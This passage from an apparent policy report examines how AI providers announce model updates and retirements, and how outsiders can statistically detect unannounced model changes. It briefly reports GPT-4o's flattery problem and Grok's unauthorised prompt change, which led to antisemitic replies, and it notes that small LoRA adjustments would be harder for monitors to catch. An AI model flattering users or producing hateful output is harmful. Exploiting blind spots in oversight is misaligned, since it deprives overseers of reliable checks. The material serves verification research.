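A duty to announce intended updates would have covered this case, because OpenAI planned the change, knew the date and trained new weights. But in an honest notice on April 23, OpenAI would have promised better use of feedback and memory along with fresher data, since it believed it was releasing those improvements. The notice would have been useful for its date, because outsiders would have known when to test again. It would also have gone out of date quickly. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI altered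 the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier model, which took about a day. ChatGPT's users therefore had three configurations within five days, with two in service at once during the changeovers. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations.

Anthropic's three faults in August and September 2025 were all in the serving stack, and the company did not intend any change in how its models behaved, so a duty to announce only intended changes in behaviour would have missed all three. A duty to announce every deployment would have covered the change that spread the misrouting on August 29, which was a routine adjustment to load balancing (how a provider shares out requests among its machines). But if providers had to announce every such change, a foreign office would receive many notices and have no way to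 pick out the one that mattered.

At the peak, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, but that figure doesn't show how unevenly the errors fell across conversations. Over the whole period, about 30% of active Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. In a test made up of long conversations, some would have been degraded nearly throughout and others not at all. An evaluator who averaged them would have reported a level of performance that matched neither group.

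Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limit when engineers can read users' conversations, which made the complaints harder to investigate. The fault in the sampling code was particularly hard to find. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that one type of chip sometimes dropped the most probable token, and had added a workaround. When it removed the workaround in August 2025, believing it had fixed the cause, it exposed a deeper fault that appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

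The repair did change behaviour deliberately. Anthropic replaced an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens with an exact one and warned that sampling might include slightly different tokens as a result. It added that, in rare cases, customers might want to readjust the setting that controls how many candidates the model samples from. A duty to announce intended updates would have required Anthropic to give notice of the repair but not of the fault.

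### Grok and the limits of a public register

On May 14, 2025, someone altered the system prompt (the instructions given to the model) for xAI's Grok account that answers posts on X, so that it gave a particular response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. TechCentral's *Grok's South Africa blunder raises alarms over chatbot oversight* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI said the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. A notification duty would not have helped, because a company can't announce a change that an employee makes without its knowledge.

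xAI responded with something close to the public register that a verifier would like to have. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change, as IT-Online reported. The promise came under test less than two months later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated some code that feeds into the X account, and the update brought back a set of old instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok produced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and xAI disabled it after the update had been live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The underlying language model had nothing to do with it, xAI insisted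 in a passage that NDTV quoted.

When xAI published the sentences it blamed, people could check them against the public history of its prompts. Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the sentence about political correctness did not appear anywhere in that history. xAI's staff updated the repository by hand, so it contained only the prompts they knew about and remembered to copy. Willison recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live. This would help verifiers because an automatic log would also record accidental and unauthorised changes, as long as it took the text from the running system and not from the file staff believed to be in use.

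The July update was intentional, so a duty that covered the code around a model would have applied to it. A few days before the scandal, Elon Musk had promoted an update that would "significantly" improve Grok's answers, but his announcement gave outsiders nothing they could check. According to a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI changed Grok 4's prompts again later in July, after the model had searched the web for its own surname and for Musk's opinions, and this time posted the details on GitHub. Publishing changes by hand can evidently work when a company makes them under public scrutiny.

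### A coding tool in 2026

The decline of Claude Code in spring 2026 involved several of these problems in the product around the model. The first change was deliberate: Anthropic lowered the default reasoning level. Its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits, so it could have included a rough estimate of the effect in a public notice.

Anthropic could not have announced the March 26 fault in advance because it did not know the fault existed. It meant to delete a model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. A programming error caused the deletion to repeat at every later turn. The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests, and two unrelated internal experiments hid the symptoms from staff. Finding the cause took more than a week. A notice of the intended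 change would have described a small saving for people who return to idle sessions, but readers who knew the date of the change might still have connected it with the forgetfulness that users were complaining about.

Besides the limit of 25 words between steps, April's addition to the system prompt limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic had tested the addition for several weeks without seeing a decline, and found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations while investigating the complaints. If the company had published a test result with the change on April 16, it would have reported, in good faith, that performance had not changed.

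Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has built tools that make those changes easier to audit. It will therefore have an internal record of most of what a public changelog entry would need. That doesn't settle whether it should publish the record, since competitors and people looking for weaknesses would also read it.

### An early measurement of drift

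Outsiders were comparing versions of ChatGPT's models well before these incidents. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They complained that nobody outside OpenAI could see when or how it updated the models. In the first version of the paper, they reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, a result that drew particular attention.

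Many people took the study's findings as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. According to tairc's *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to how the public was discussing the study. OpenAI had openly offered the March and June models as different versions, so the researchers had not uncovered a secret change. A change in behaviour also does not necessarily mean a loss of ability.

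The prime-number test illustrates the second point. The original test contained only primes, so a model could score well or badly by habitually giving the same answer, without doing any arithmetic. In a later version of the test, Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *Analyzing ChatGPT’s Behavior Shifts Over Time*, asked GPT-4 to tell primes from composite numbers. Accuracy still fell, but less sharply, from 84% to 51%. A model that always answers "not prime" would score zero on a list of primes and 50% on an even mixture, which is close to what the June version scored on each test. The researchers attribute part of the decline to a change in how GPT-4 followed instructions, because the June version was less likely to work through a problem step by step when asked to.

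tairc notes something similar in programming, where code from the newer models at first seemed less likely to run but did better once the researchers had corrected some superficial formatting. A customer whose software runs a model's code directly would still have had a broken product, regardless of the model's underlying ability. A safety institute's finding that a model refuses certain requests can become false if the model's behaviour changes, even when its abilities don't, and one badly chosen test can make it seem that a model has lost an ability it still has.

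### What a fuller entry would contain

Under semantic versioning, software developers raise the first part of a version number when an update may break programs that rely on the old behaviour. *Your Model Update Is a Breaking Change* (tianpan.co, 2026) criticises providers for giving customers no such warning when they change a model under the same ID. The provider treats the change as a routine deployment that has passed a few overall tests, but it alters part of the customer's product without her choosing to upgrade. The article proposes a "behavioral changelog" that would describe how a model's answers differ from the day before.

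Existing changelog entries cover technical compatibility better than behavior. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it told developers that the model could not run with reasoning turned off and that they would need a particular endpoint to connect it to tools. A programmer can act on that information, but she can't learn from the entry whether Astra declines more medical questions than its predecessor or agrees more readily with a mistaken user.

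The two companies' own publications show how much more a provider can disclose about faults. The table compares OpenAI's entry on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with Anthropic's postmortem of its three infrastructure faults.

| Information | OpenAI, September 25, 2026 | Anthropic, September 17, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When the fault began | Not given | Given for each fault |
| When the repair took effect | Date of the entry | Given for each fault and, for the misrouting, each seller |
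| Part of the system | Image encoding | Router, chip configuration, sampling code |
| Share of requests affected | Not given | Given for the misrouting only |
| Where customers met the fault | OpenAI's endpoint and Codex | Anthropic's endpoint and, for the misrouting, two other sellers |
| Test scores before and after | None | None |
| New identifier for the repaired state | None | None |

The comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI wrote a short notice on the day of a repair and Anthropic wrote a long account after an investigation. Anthropic also said it doesn't typically share this much technical detail. But a start date and the affected component take only one line each, and an institute could use them to decide which of its old results to throw away. Neither company gave an identifier for the repaired system or scores from the same test before and after the repair, which are the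 two items that would help most with a list of versions.

Such scores would need some context. Suppose a model answers a share *p* of test questions correctly, and the developer gives *n* questions to the old version and *n* to the new one. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores, a measure of how far it would vary by chance, is about

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

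If two model versions each score near 60% on a 500-question test, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 3.1 percentage points, treating the scores as independent. A three-point drop could easily be chance, and a developer could easily report "no significant change" after a real drop of that size. With 4,800 questions, the standard error falls to one point. A changelog entry that gave a score without the number of questions would be hard to interpret, and a company that wanted to report no change could run a small test.

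The choice of evaluation questions matters at least as much. OpenAI could have published every evaluation it ran on GPT-4o in April 2025, and readers would have learned nothing about flattery because OpenAI had not tested for it. A verifier would do better to treat a developer's scores as claims and repeat the measurement with her own questions. To do so, she needs access to both versions at the same time for at least a few weeks. She can't get this when a provider repairs a model in place, because the old version disappears on the day of the changelog entry.

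## Deprecation schedules and retired versions

Providers give much more warning when they withdraw a version than when they fix one in place. A withdrawal breaks customers' software, so the provider has to tell them when it will happen and what to use instead. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise a minimum notice period, and outsiders can check these promises against the companies' published dates.

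### From active to shut down

OpenAI classifies each model as active, deprecated or shut down. An active model accepts requests and has no announced retirement. A deprecated model still accepts requests, but OpenAI has announced its retirement. A shut-down model no longer accepts requests through OpenAI's standard API for developers.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* has similar states, with the last called "retired", and adds "legacy" for a model that will no longer receive updates. That label could help a verifier by marking a version that had stopped changing, but no model in Anthropic's status table for October 2026 has it. The definition also implies that active models receive updates, and Anthropic doesn't explain on that page how this fits its promise not to change the weights and configuration behind an ID. The updates may be repairs to the rest of the serving stack.

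OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. Image generators and specialised variants, such as the Codex programming models, get at least three months. Previews may get as little as two weeks. All of these periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for every publicly released model.

OpenAI can also change the terms. In early August 2026, its *Deprecations* did not yet include image generators in the three-month class. It also promised as much notice as reasonably possible if safety or compliance forced an early retirement, but OpenAI had removed that promise by November 18. OpenAI gave gpt-image-1.5 six months' notice in June and gpt-image-2 three months' notice in November.

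Anthropic gives shorter notice, but it publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release. For example, it released Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and lists September 22, 2027 as its earliest retirement date. Anthropic calls these dates tentative, but an institute planning to test a model for two months can use them to choose one that should stay available until the work is done.

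Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, which resell Claude, set their own retirement dates for it, so a version can be retired on one service and still be available on another. On Microsoft's Azure, new customers lose access to a model on its deprecation date, and some models have only a retirement date, with no deprecation period, according to a copy of Microsoft's guide *Model retirements*. Google publishes a list of shutdown dates for its own Gemini API. The AI Tools History Archive, citing that list, gives June 1, 2026 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google gave only eleven days' notice for gemini-3-pro-preview.

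### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4

Two large models from 2025 show how much the difference in notice matters. The release date for Opus 4 comes from endoflife.date, an independent site that tracks when software support ends.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | August 7, 2025 | May 22, 2025 |
| Announcement of withdrawal | June 11, 2026 | April 14, 2026 |
| End of service | December 11, 2026 | June 15, 2026 |
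| Notice | 183 days | 62 days |
| Release to end of service | 491 days | 389 days |

Suppose an institute tested both models in March 2026 and published its report on June 16. Anthropic would have announced Opus 4's retirement while the institute was writing and retired the model the day before publication, so no reader could have repeated the tests on Anthropic's API. Readers would have had almost six months to repeat the GPT-5 tests.

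Every retirement in Anthropic's published history came at least 60 days after the announcement, as the company had promised. In 2025 it often gave more notice, including about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3. Since December 2025 it has stayed close to the minimum, giving 60 to 62 days each time, including for Opus 4.5, which endoflife.date lists as deprecated on November 23, 2026 and due to retire on January 22, 2027.

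### Three months where the policy promised six

In October 2026, OpenAI twice gave about three months' notice for models that seem to qualify for six months. On October 1, it announced that tts-1 and tts-1-hd would shut down on January 6, 2027. These speech models don't obviously belong to a class with a shorter minimum notice period. On October 14, it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions would shut down on January 14, 2027. The table compares these notices with others from the same year.

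| Models | Class under OpenAI's policy | Notice date | Shutdown | Days given | Minimum promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, o3 | Generally available | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 183 | Six months |
| GPT-5.1 | Generally available | October 1, 2026 | April 1, 2027 | 182 | Six months |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Specialised variant | October 1, 2026 | April 1, 2027 | 182 | Three months |
| tts-1, tts-1-hd | Apparently generally available | October 1, 2026 | January 6, 2027 | 97 | Six months |
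| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and minis | Generally available | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 92 | Six months |
| gpt-5.5-cyber-preview | Preview | November 5, 2026 | February 1, 2027 | 88 | As little as two weeks |

OpenAI doesn't seem to have given an earlier notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that would explain the gap. It gives October 14 as the notice date, and on August 3 its list of upcoming shutdowns did not include these snapshots. In April it had announced the end of the May 2024 GPT-4o snapshot, but that notice did not cover the later ones. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT, but said that nothing was changing in the API "at this time".

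Another explanation, that the models belong to a class with shorter notice, is hard to defend. They are not previews, and they don't match OpenAI's examples of specialised variants, which are chat, Codex and deep research models. Small size doesn't explain the minis' shorter notice either, because GPT-5 mini got six months.

That leaves the exception for safety or compliance, but OpenAI's entry doesn't invoke it or give any other reason, as Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) also noted. If a safety problem forced the early date, a verifier would want to know about that problem more than about the shutdown. If there was no such problem, OpenAI broke its own policy. Outsiders can't tell from the entry which happened, and they would have the same difficulty under a legal duty that let a company use an exception without saying so.

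Customers had relied on the longer period. In May 2026, a developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* told others to expect six months' notice for GPT-4.1. On October 30, someone complained in the title of a new OpenAI Developer Forum thread that the shutdown came "without required notice". The thread had no replies by mid-November.

### One model, several end dates

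OpenAI's notice periods apply to its API, and consumers get less notice. Willison reported that when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI removed the older models from ChatGPT with no deprecation period. After complaints, its chief executive, Sam Altman, brought back GPT-4o and promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. OpenAI eventually gave fifteen days' notice, from January 29 to February 13, 2026, although some business customers could keep using GPT-4o inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

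GPT-4.1 also left ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but it remained in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, until June 1, the date given in GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026). It remains available on OpenAI's own API until January 14, 2027, eleven months after it left ChatGPT. By contrast, standard GPT-4o deployments on Azure were due to end on March 31, 2026, well before OpenAI's date, according to a reply on Microsoft's help forum to Patel (2026), a developer worried about his company's software.

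Retirement dates can differ between services, so a list of versions needs an end date for each service. The differences can help a verifier, who may still be able to use a model through one seller after another has retired it, though perhaps with a different serving stack.

### What a verifier gains and loses

Retirement keeps the list of live versions short. On October 23, 2026, OpenAI shut down about a dozen older models, including the original GPT-4 and o1. Batista (2026) reported the shutdown in *Fim de uma era*. A foreign office could then stop monitoring all of them, because customers could no longer reach them through the standard API. Findings about their capabilities also matter less for public safety once the public can't use the models.

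The findings still matter for other purposes that need the old version, such as checking whether an institute's method was sound or measuring how models change over the years. For example, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that are now retired. OpenAI shut down both GPT-3.5 snapshots in September 2024, the March version of GPT-4 in March 2026 and the June version in October 2026. Anyone who now doubts the result on prime numbers can study the answers the researchers saved, but can't put new questions to the models on OpenAI's standard API. Because OpenAI published the schedule, researchers could have planned to run any remaining tests a month before the last shutdown.

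A deprecation period gives testers time to compare an old version with its replacement, if the replacement is already available. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, 2026 and announced two days later that Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30, so testers had access to both for 63 days. For GPT-5, the recommended replacement changed during the notice period, from gpt-5.6-sol in August to gpt-6.1-sol in November, so a customer who finished a comparison in the summer may have had to do another.

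Providers also withdraw settings and tools used for testing. Anthropic's Claude 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but its default. An institute that tested Opus 4.6 at temperature zero cannot run the same test on Opus 4.7, and a difference between the two scores might come partly from the sampling. OpenAI is closing its Evals platform, where customers stored and ran their tests, on November 30, 2026. Anyone who kept a test only there would have to move it to other software before repeating it, even on a model still in service.

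### Preserved weights and private access

Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that researchers then lose access for "ongoing and comparative studies". It has committed to preserving the weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Its deprecation page gives no date for this, and no procedure for researchers or public authorities to request access in the meantime.

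Because the weights of Opus 4 are preserved, an institute could repeat a test of what the model could do if Anthropic loaded them onto a server. Repeating a test of what the product refused would also require the rest of the serving stack from that time, whereas Anthropic's commitment, as its deprecation page describes it, covers the weights. As with a live model, the institute would have to trust Anthropic to load the right file.

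OpenAI makes no similar promise about weights on its deprecation page. In a forum post titled *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a developer asked OpenAI whether it would keep or delete GPT-4o's weights. He wanted only an account of what happens to the model, not access to it. In some cases, OpenAI's customers can keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity, meaning machines reserved for them. They have to ask the sales team, and OpenAI doesn't publish the price or which models qualify.

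An institute with enough money might be able to use a retired model this way if OpenAI agreed. The arrangement also complicates any list of versions, because a model marked as shut down may still be answering requests for a few private customers, and a foreign office that had crossed it off its list would not know.

### Shutdown dates that software can read

Developers had long asked OpenAI for retirement dates in a form their programs could use. In the forum thread *Expose Model Deprecation Dates Through the API*, one developer wanted his system to warn him when a feature depended on a model about to be retired. In spring 2026, PranavRamalingam complained in *Model status uncertainty in modelsList API* that developers had to guess a model's status from words such as "preview" in its name.

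By the end of August, OpenAI had added a field called shutdown_date to the list of available models that programs can request from its models endpoint. According to OpenAI's *List models*, each entry gives the model's ID, creation time, owner and, optionally, shutdown date. The shutdown_date field contains a date such as 2026-10-23, or "null" if OpenAI has not announced one.

A verifier with an account could collect this list every day and compare it with the previous day's. A new ID would show that OpenAI had started offering a model or an alias, and a new date would show that it had announced a withdrawal. She would have to save each copy, because the endpoint lists only available models. Oracle's *Get notified about model retirement dates in OCI Generative AI* (2025) describes a more direct warning. On Oracle's cloud, every reply from a deprecated model includes a header giving the model's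 retirement date.

Saving copies is also wise because the public pages aren't a reliable record of past notices. In August, OpenAI's page had a long list of past shutdowns, but by November it listed only upcoming ones. Anthropic keeps its old entries but updates them. Its entry for Sonnet 4, which retired in June 2026, now recommends Sonnet 5.5, which came out three months after that retirement. Readers therefore can't tell from the entry what Anthropic told customers at the time.

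Some entries have been wrong. In April 2026, OpenAI mistakenly included text-embedding-3-small, a model for comparing texts, in a list of upcoming shutdowns it emailed to customers, according to the forum thread *Deprecation notice*. In August, OpenAI listed gpt-4-1106-preview as both shut down in March and due to be shut down in October. It also recorded shutting down the speech model gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20 on July 23, but in November it listed the same snapshot as deprecated, with a shutdown date of January 6, 2027. Either the July shutdown never happened or OpenAI brought the model back.

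An outsider can often check whether a model has been retired by sending it a request. If the request returns an error indicating that the model no longer exists, the provider has withdrawn it from that endpoint. A retirement is therefore much easier to check than a change of weights, except where the provider redirects the old name to a newer model, as Google sometimes does.

Deprecation schedules cover only withdrawals, so they give no warning of changes to a version that stays in service. For example, OpenAI's repair of gpt-6-sol in September 2026 did not involve a shutdown, so a deprecation schedule would not have covered it. OpenAI's models endpoint has fields for a model's creation and shutdown dates, but none for the date OpenAI last changed the model's behavior.

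## Detecting an unannounced change from outside

Because OpenAI does not publish when a model's behaviour last changed, outsiders have to estimate the date from the model's replies. Suppose a verifier saved a set of replies in March and collects another from the same endpoint in June. She wants to know whether both sets could have come from the same model in the same serving stack. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem. Let *P* be the probability distribution over possible replies in March, and *Q* the distribution in June. Her null hypothesis is that *P* = *Q*, and she rejects it if the two sets differ by more than chance would easily explain.

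A user can't detect a model change just by checking whether replies match word for word, because sampling and server load make them vary even when the model stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, and the log probability of each likely next token fluctuated around its average. A useful test therefore compares averages or frequencies over many replies.

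One option is to rerun a benchmark regularly, but this is expensive. DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. That is about $365 per model per year, which a safety institute could afford for a few models but perhaps not for every endpoint it wants to monitor. Researchers have since looked for tests cheap enough to run every hour.

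### Tracking log probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues' method, log probability tracking, works on endpoints that return log probabilities.

1. The tester sends the prompt "x" *N* times and asks for one token of output each time, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. Endpoints that support this return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Later, she sends the same *N* requests again.
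3. Some tokens appear in one reply's list but not in another's. A missing token can't be more probable than the last one on the list, so she gives it that token's log probability.
4. For each token *i*, she averages the log probability over the *N* earlier replies and over the *N* later ones.
5. She takes the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and averages these differences over all *n* tokens:

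$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose three tokens had average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.6 and −2.9 in March, and −0.6, −1.4 and −2.9 in June. Then *S* = (0.1 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.1. Whether 0.1 is large depends on how much this endpoint normally fluctuates. The tester can check this with a permutation test, which requires no theory of the fluctuations. She pools all 2*N* replies, splits them at random into two groups of *N*, and computes *S* again, repeating this many times. If the model has not changed, the March and June labels are arbitrary, and a random split should often give an *S* as large as the real one. The p-value is the share of random splits with an *S* at least that large. If 3 splits in 1,000 reach 0.1, the p-value is 0.003, and she has good evidence of a change.

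A single letter is enough of a prompt to detect a change because further training, or storing the weights in fewer bits, typically alters all of a model's weights and so shifts the next-token probabilities after almost any prompt. In the researchers' tests, longer prompts of up to 33 tokens improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

The TinyChange benchmark measures each method's sensitivity using five open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights and 58 altered copies of each. The copies were made by fine-tuning the models (training them a little further), deleting some weights or adding random noise. Each method is rated by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a pair of models that differ than to a pair that are the same. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

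| Method | Replies it compares | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | One token after "x" | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Benchmark accuracy | Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the difference in accuracy between them is uncertain. Their costs clearly differ, by a factor of more than 2,000. These costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and correspond to one request per prompt per hour. Each test in the benchmark used ten samples from each side, so at that rate a tester would need ten hours to collect a new set.

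The new method did especially well on small changes. It could reliably detect the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the algebra questions could detect deletions only when one weight in sixteen was removed, and model equality testing only when half were. It could also detect a single step of full fine-tuning. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training small add-on matrices, because it changes the weights much less. In the smallest model, one step of LoRA changed them about 1/3,000 as much as one step of full fine-tuning. A developer who adjusted a commercial model this way would be harder to catch.

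### What 189 endpoints showed

Chauvin and colleagues then ran their method on real services. They queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in the second half of 2025, and collected over 1.7 million replies.

At the usual 5% significance level, an hourly test would produce about 438 false alarms a year on a single endpoint that never changed. The researchers also had no record of when real changes happened, so they couldn't tune the test against known cases and chose a very strict rule instead. Each hour they compared two adjacent windows of 24 replies, roughly one day with the next, and flagged a change only if *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint and also above 1.0.

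That second condition is demanding. Log probabilities use natural logarithms, so an *S* of 1.0 means that the listed tokens had become, on average, about 2.7 times more or less likely. A single step of fine-tuning would probably cause a much smaller change. The benchmark therefore measures what the method can detect in a controlled comparison, while the field study counts only large shifts.

| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Years of observation, all endpoints together |
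|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| All ten providers | 0.86 | 37 | 189 | 42.8 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were on open-weight models, which anyone can download but which customers often pay another company to run. In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about changes they had noticed by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

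OpenAI's zero is the most interesting number for anyone relying on pinned versions, and it is easy to read too much into it. Suppose that changes large enough to trigger the rule arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per endpoint per year. The chance of seeing none in 6.9 endpoint-years is

$$P(0)=e^{-6.9\lambda}$$

At the overall rate of 0.86, the chance is about 0.3%, so OpenAI's endpoints almost certainly changed less often than the study's average. But at a rate of 0.43 the chance is 5%, so the data are compatible with roughly eight large changes a year across the 19 endpoints.

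Even this bound assumes that the endpoints change independently, but OpenAI presumably runs many of its models on shared software. At the extreme, if every change affected all 19 endpoints at once, the study would be equivalent to watching one endpoint for a little over four months, and would rule out only rates above about eight such changes a year. The data also don't rule out smaller changes, which the rule would have ignored.

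The same model can also appear more stable from one seller than from another. The researchers flagged a change in gpt-4o on Azure but none in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 on OpenAI's own service between June and December. The log probabilities are consistent with either a change to Microsoft's serving stack or a move of the Azure name to another snapshot.

### Prompts with two tied answers

Chauvin and colleagues checked 710 endpoints reachable through OpenRouter and found that only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed border input tracking, which needs only the text of the reply (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

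A border input is a prompt after which two or more tokens tie for the highest score. Take two tokens whose scores differ by a gap *d*, and ignore the others. From the formula for sampling at temperature *T*, the probability of the first token is

$$P_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

If the tokens tie, the gap *d* is zero and each token appears half the time at any temperature. If an update changes the gap from 0 to 0.01, the first token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need more than 100,000 replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a few replies are enough. If the update instead changed the gap from 2 to 2.01, the model would give the same token every time at the low temperature before and after the update, so the tester would not detect the change.

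The researchers prove this in general, using a signal-to-noise ratio that determines how well even the best possible test can do. With two tokens it reduces to

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{P_1(1-P_1)\,g^2}{T^2}$$

where *g* is the rate at which the gap changes as the update moves the weights. With a tie, *P*₁(1 − *P*₁) stays at one quarter while *T*² shrinks, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature falls. Without a tie, *P*₁(1 − *P*₁) shrinks much faster than *T*², and the ratio falls to zero.

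Exact ties between two scores are fairly common because computers round the scores and server noise shifts them, although in theory ties should almost never happen. To find them, the researchers send very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one first token. With 1,000 candidate prompts per endpoint, they found at least one such border input on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints. A tester has to repeat the search for each model, because a border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be one for a different model.

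She then samples each border input 50 times as a reference and a few more times whenever she wants to check for a change. In the simplest version, she raises an alarm if a token appears in one set and not in the other. Suppose *k* tokens tie and are equally likely, and she takes *n*₁ reference samples and *n*₂ new ones. If nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm is at most

$$k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_1}+k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_2}$$

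If the set of tied tokens has changed, let *p*₁ be the share of the old tokens that are still possible, and *p*₂ the share of the new ones that were possible before. The probability of missing the change is at most

$$p_1^{\,n_1}\,p_2^{\,n_2}$$

With two tied tokens, 50 reference samples and three new samples, the reference will almost certainly contain both tokens. The three new samples will all be the same with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so on one prompt the tester gets a false alarm in a quarter of her checks. Misses are a much smaller problem. If an update makes the model always give one of the two tokens, then *p*₁ is 1/2 and *p*₂ is 1, and she misses the change with a probability of at most 1 in 2⁵⁰.

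The researchers show that no rule can remove the trade-off, because with two tied tokens and *n* samples on each side, the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss always add up to at least 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. To reduce the errors, they use five prompts with three new samples each and average a distance over the prompts, rather than raising an alarm for any single mismatch. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the token frequencies in the two sets of samples.

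When the reference samples are split evenly between two answers, three identical new samples give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. If a tester raised an alarm only when all five prompts reached 0.5, an unchanged model would trigger it with probability (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%, assuming the prompts behave independently. An update that made the model always give one of the two answers to each prompt would trigger it every time.

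On an extended version of TinyChange with nine open models, border input tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model equality testing reached 0.61 for about the same cost and 0.88 for $67 a year. Where log probabilities were available, tracking them was still slightly better than both methods.

The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change as lasting only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI, a company that hosts open models, had announced one of these changes in its changelog. On January 29, 2026, it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two more of the eight involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 on other hosts and may be related to Together AI's redirect of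 that model, which it had announced six days earlier.

Eight changes in 23 days on 53 endpoints is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier field study. This doesn't mean that providers had started to change their models more often, because the two studies used different rules and different endpoints. The later one covered mostly cheap services, whose operators may well swap models more freely than OpenAI or Anthropic do with a flagship model.

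### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

Many other tests were built to detect the substitution of one model for another, such as when a reseller charges for one model but serves a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, distinguish this from drift, in which a model changes but the provider still regards it as the same model. A test for substitution compares the service with a trusted reference, whereas a test for drift compares it with its own earlier behavior.

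Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin devised, can do either. It scores how similar two replies are by comparing them position by position. If *k*(*x*, *y*) is that similarity, the method computes

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=E[k(x,x')]+E[k(y,y')]-2E[k(x,y)]$$

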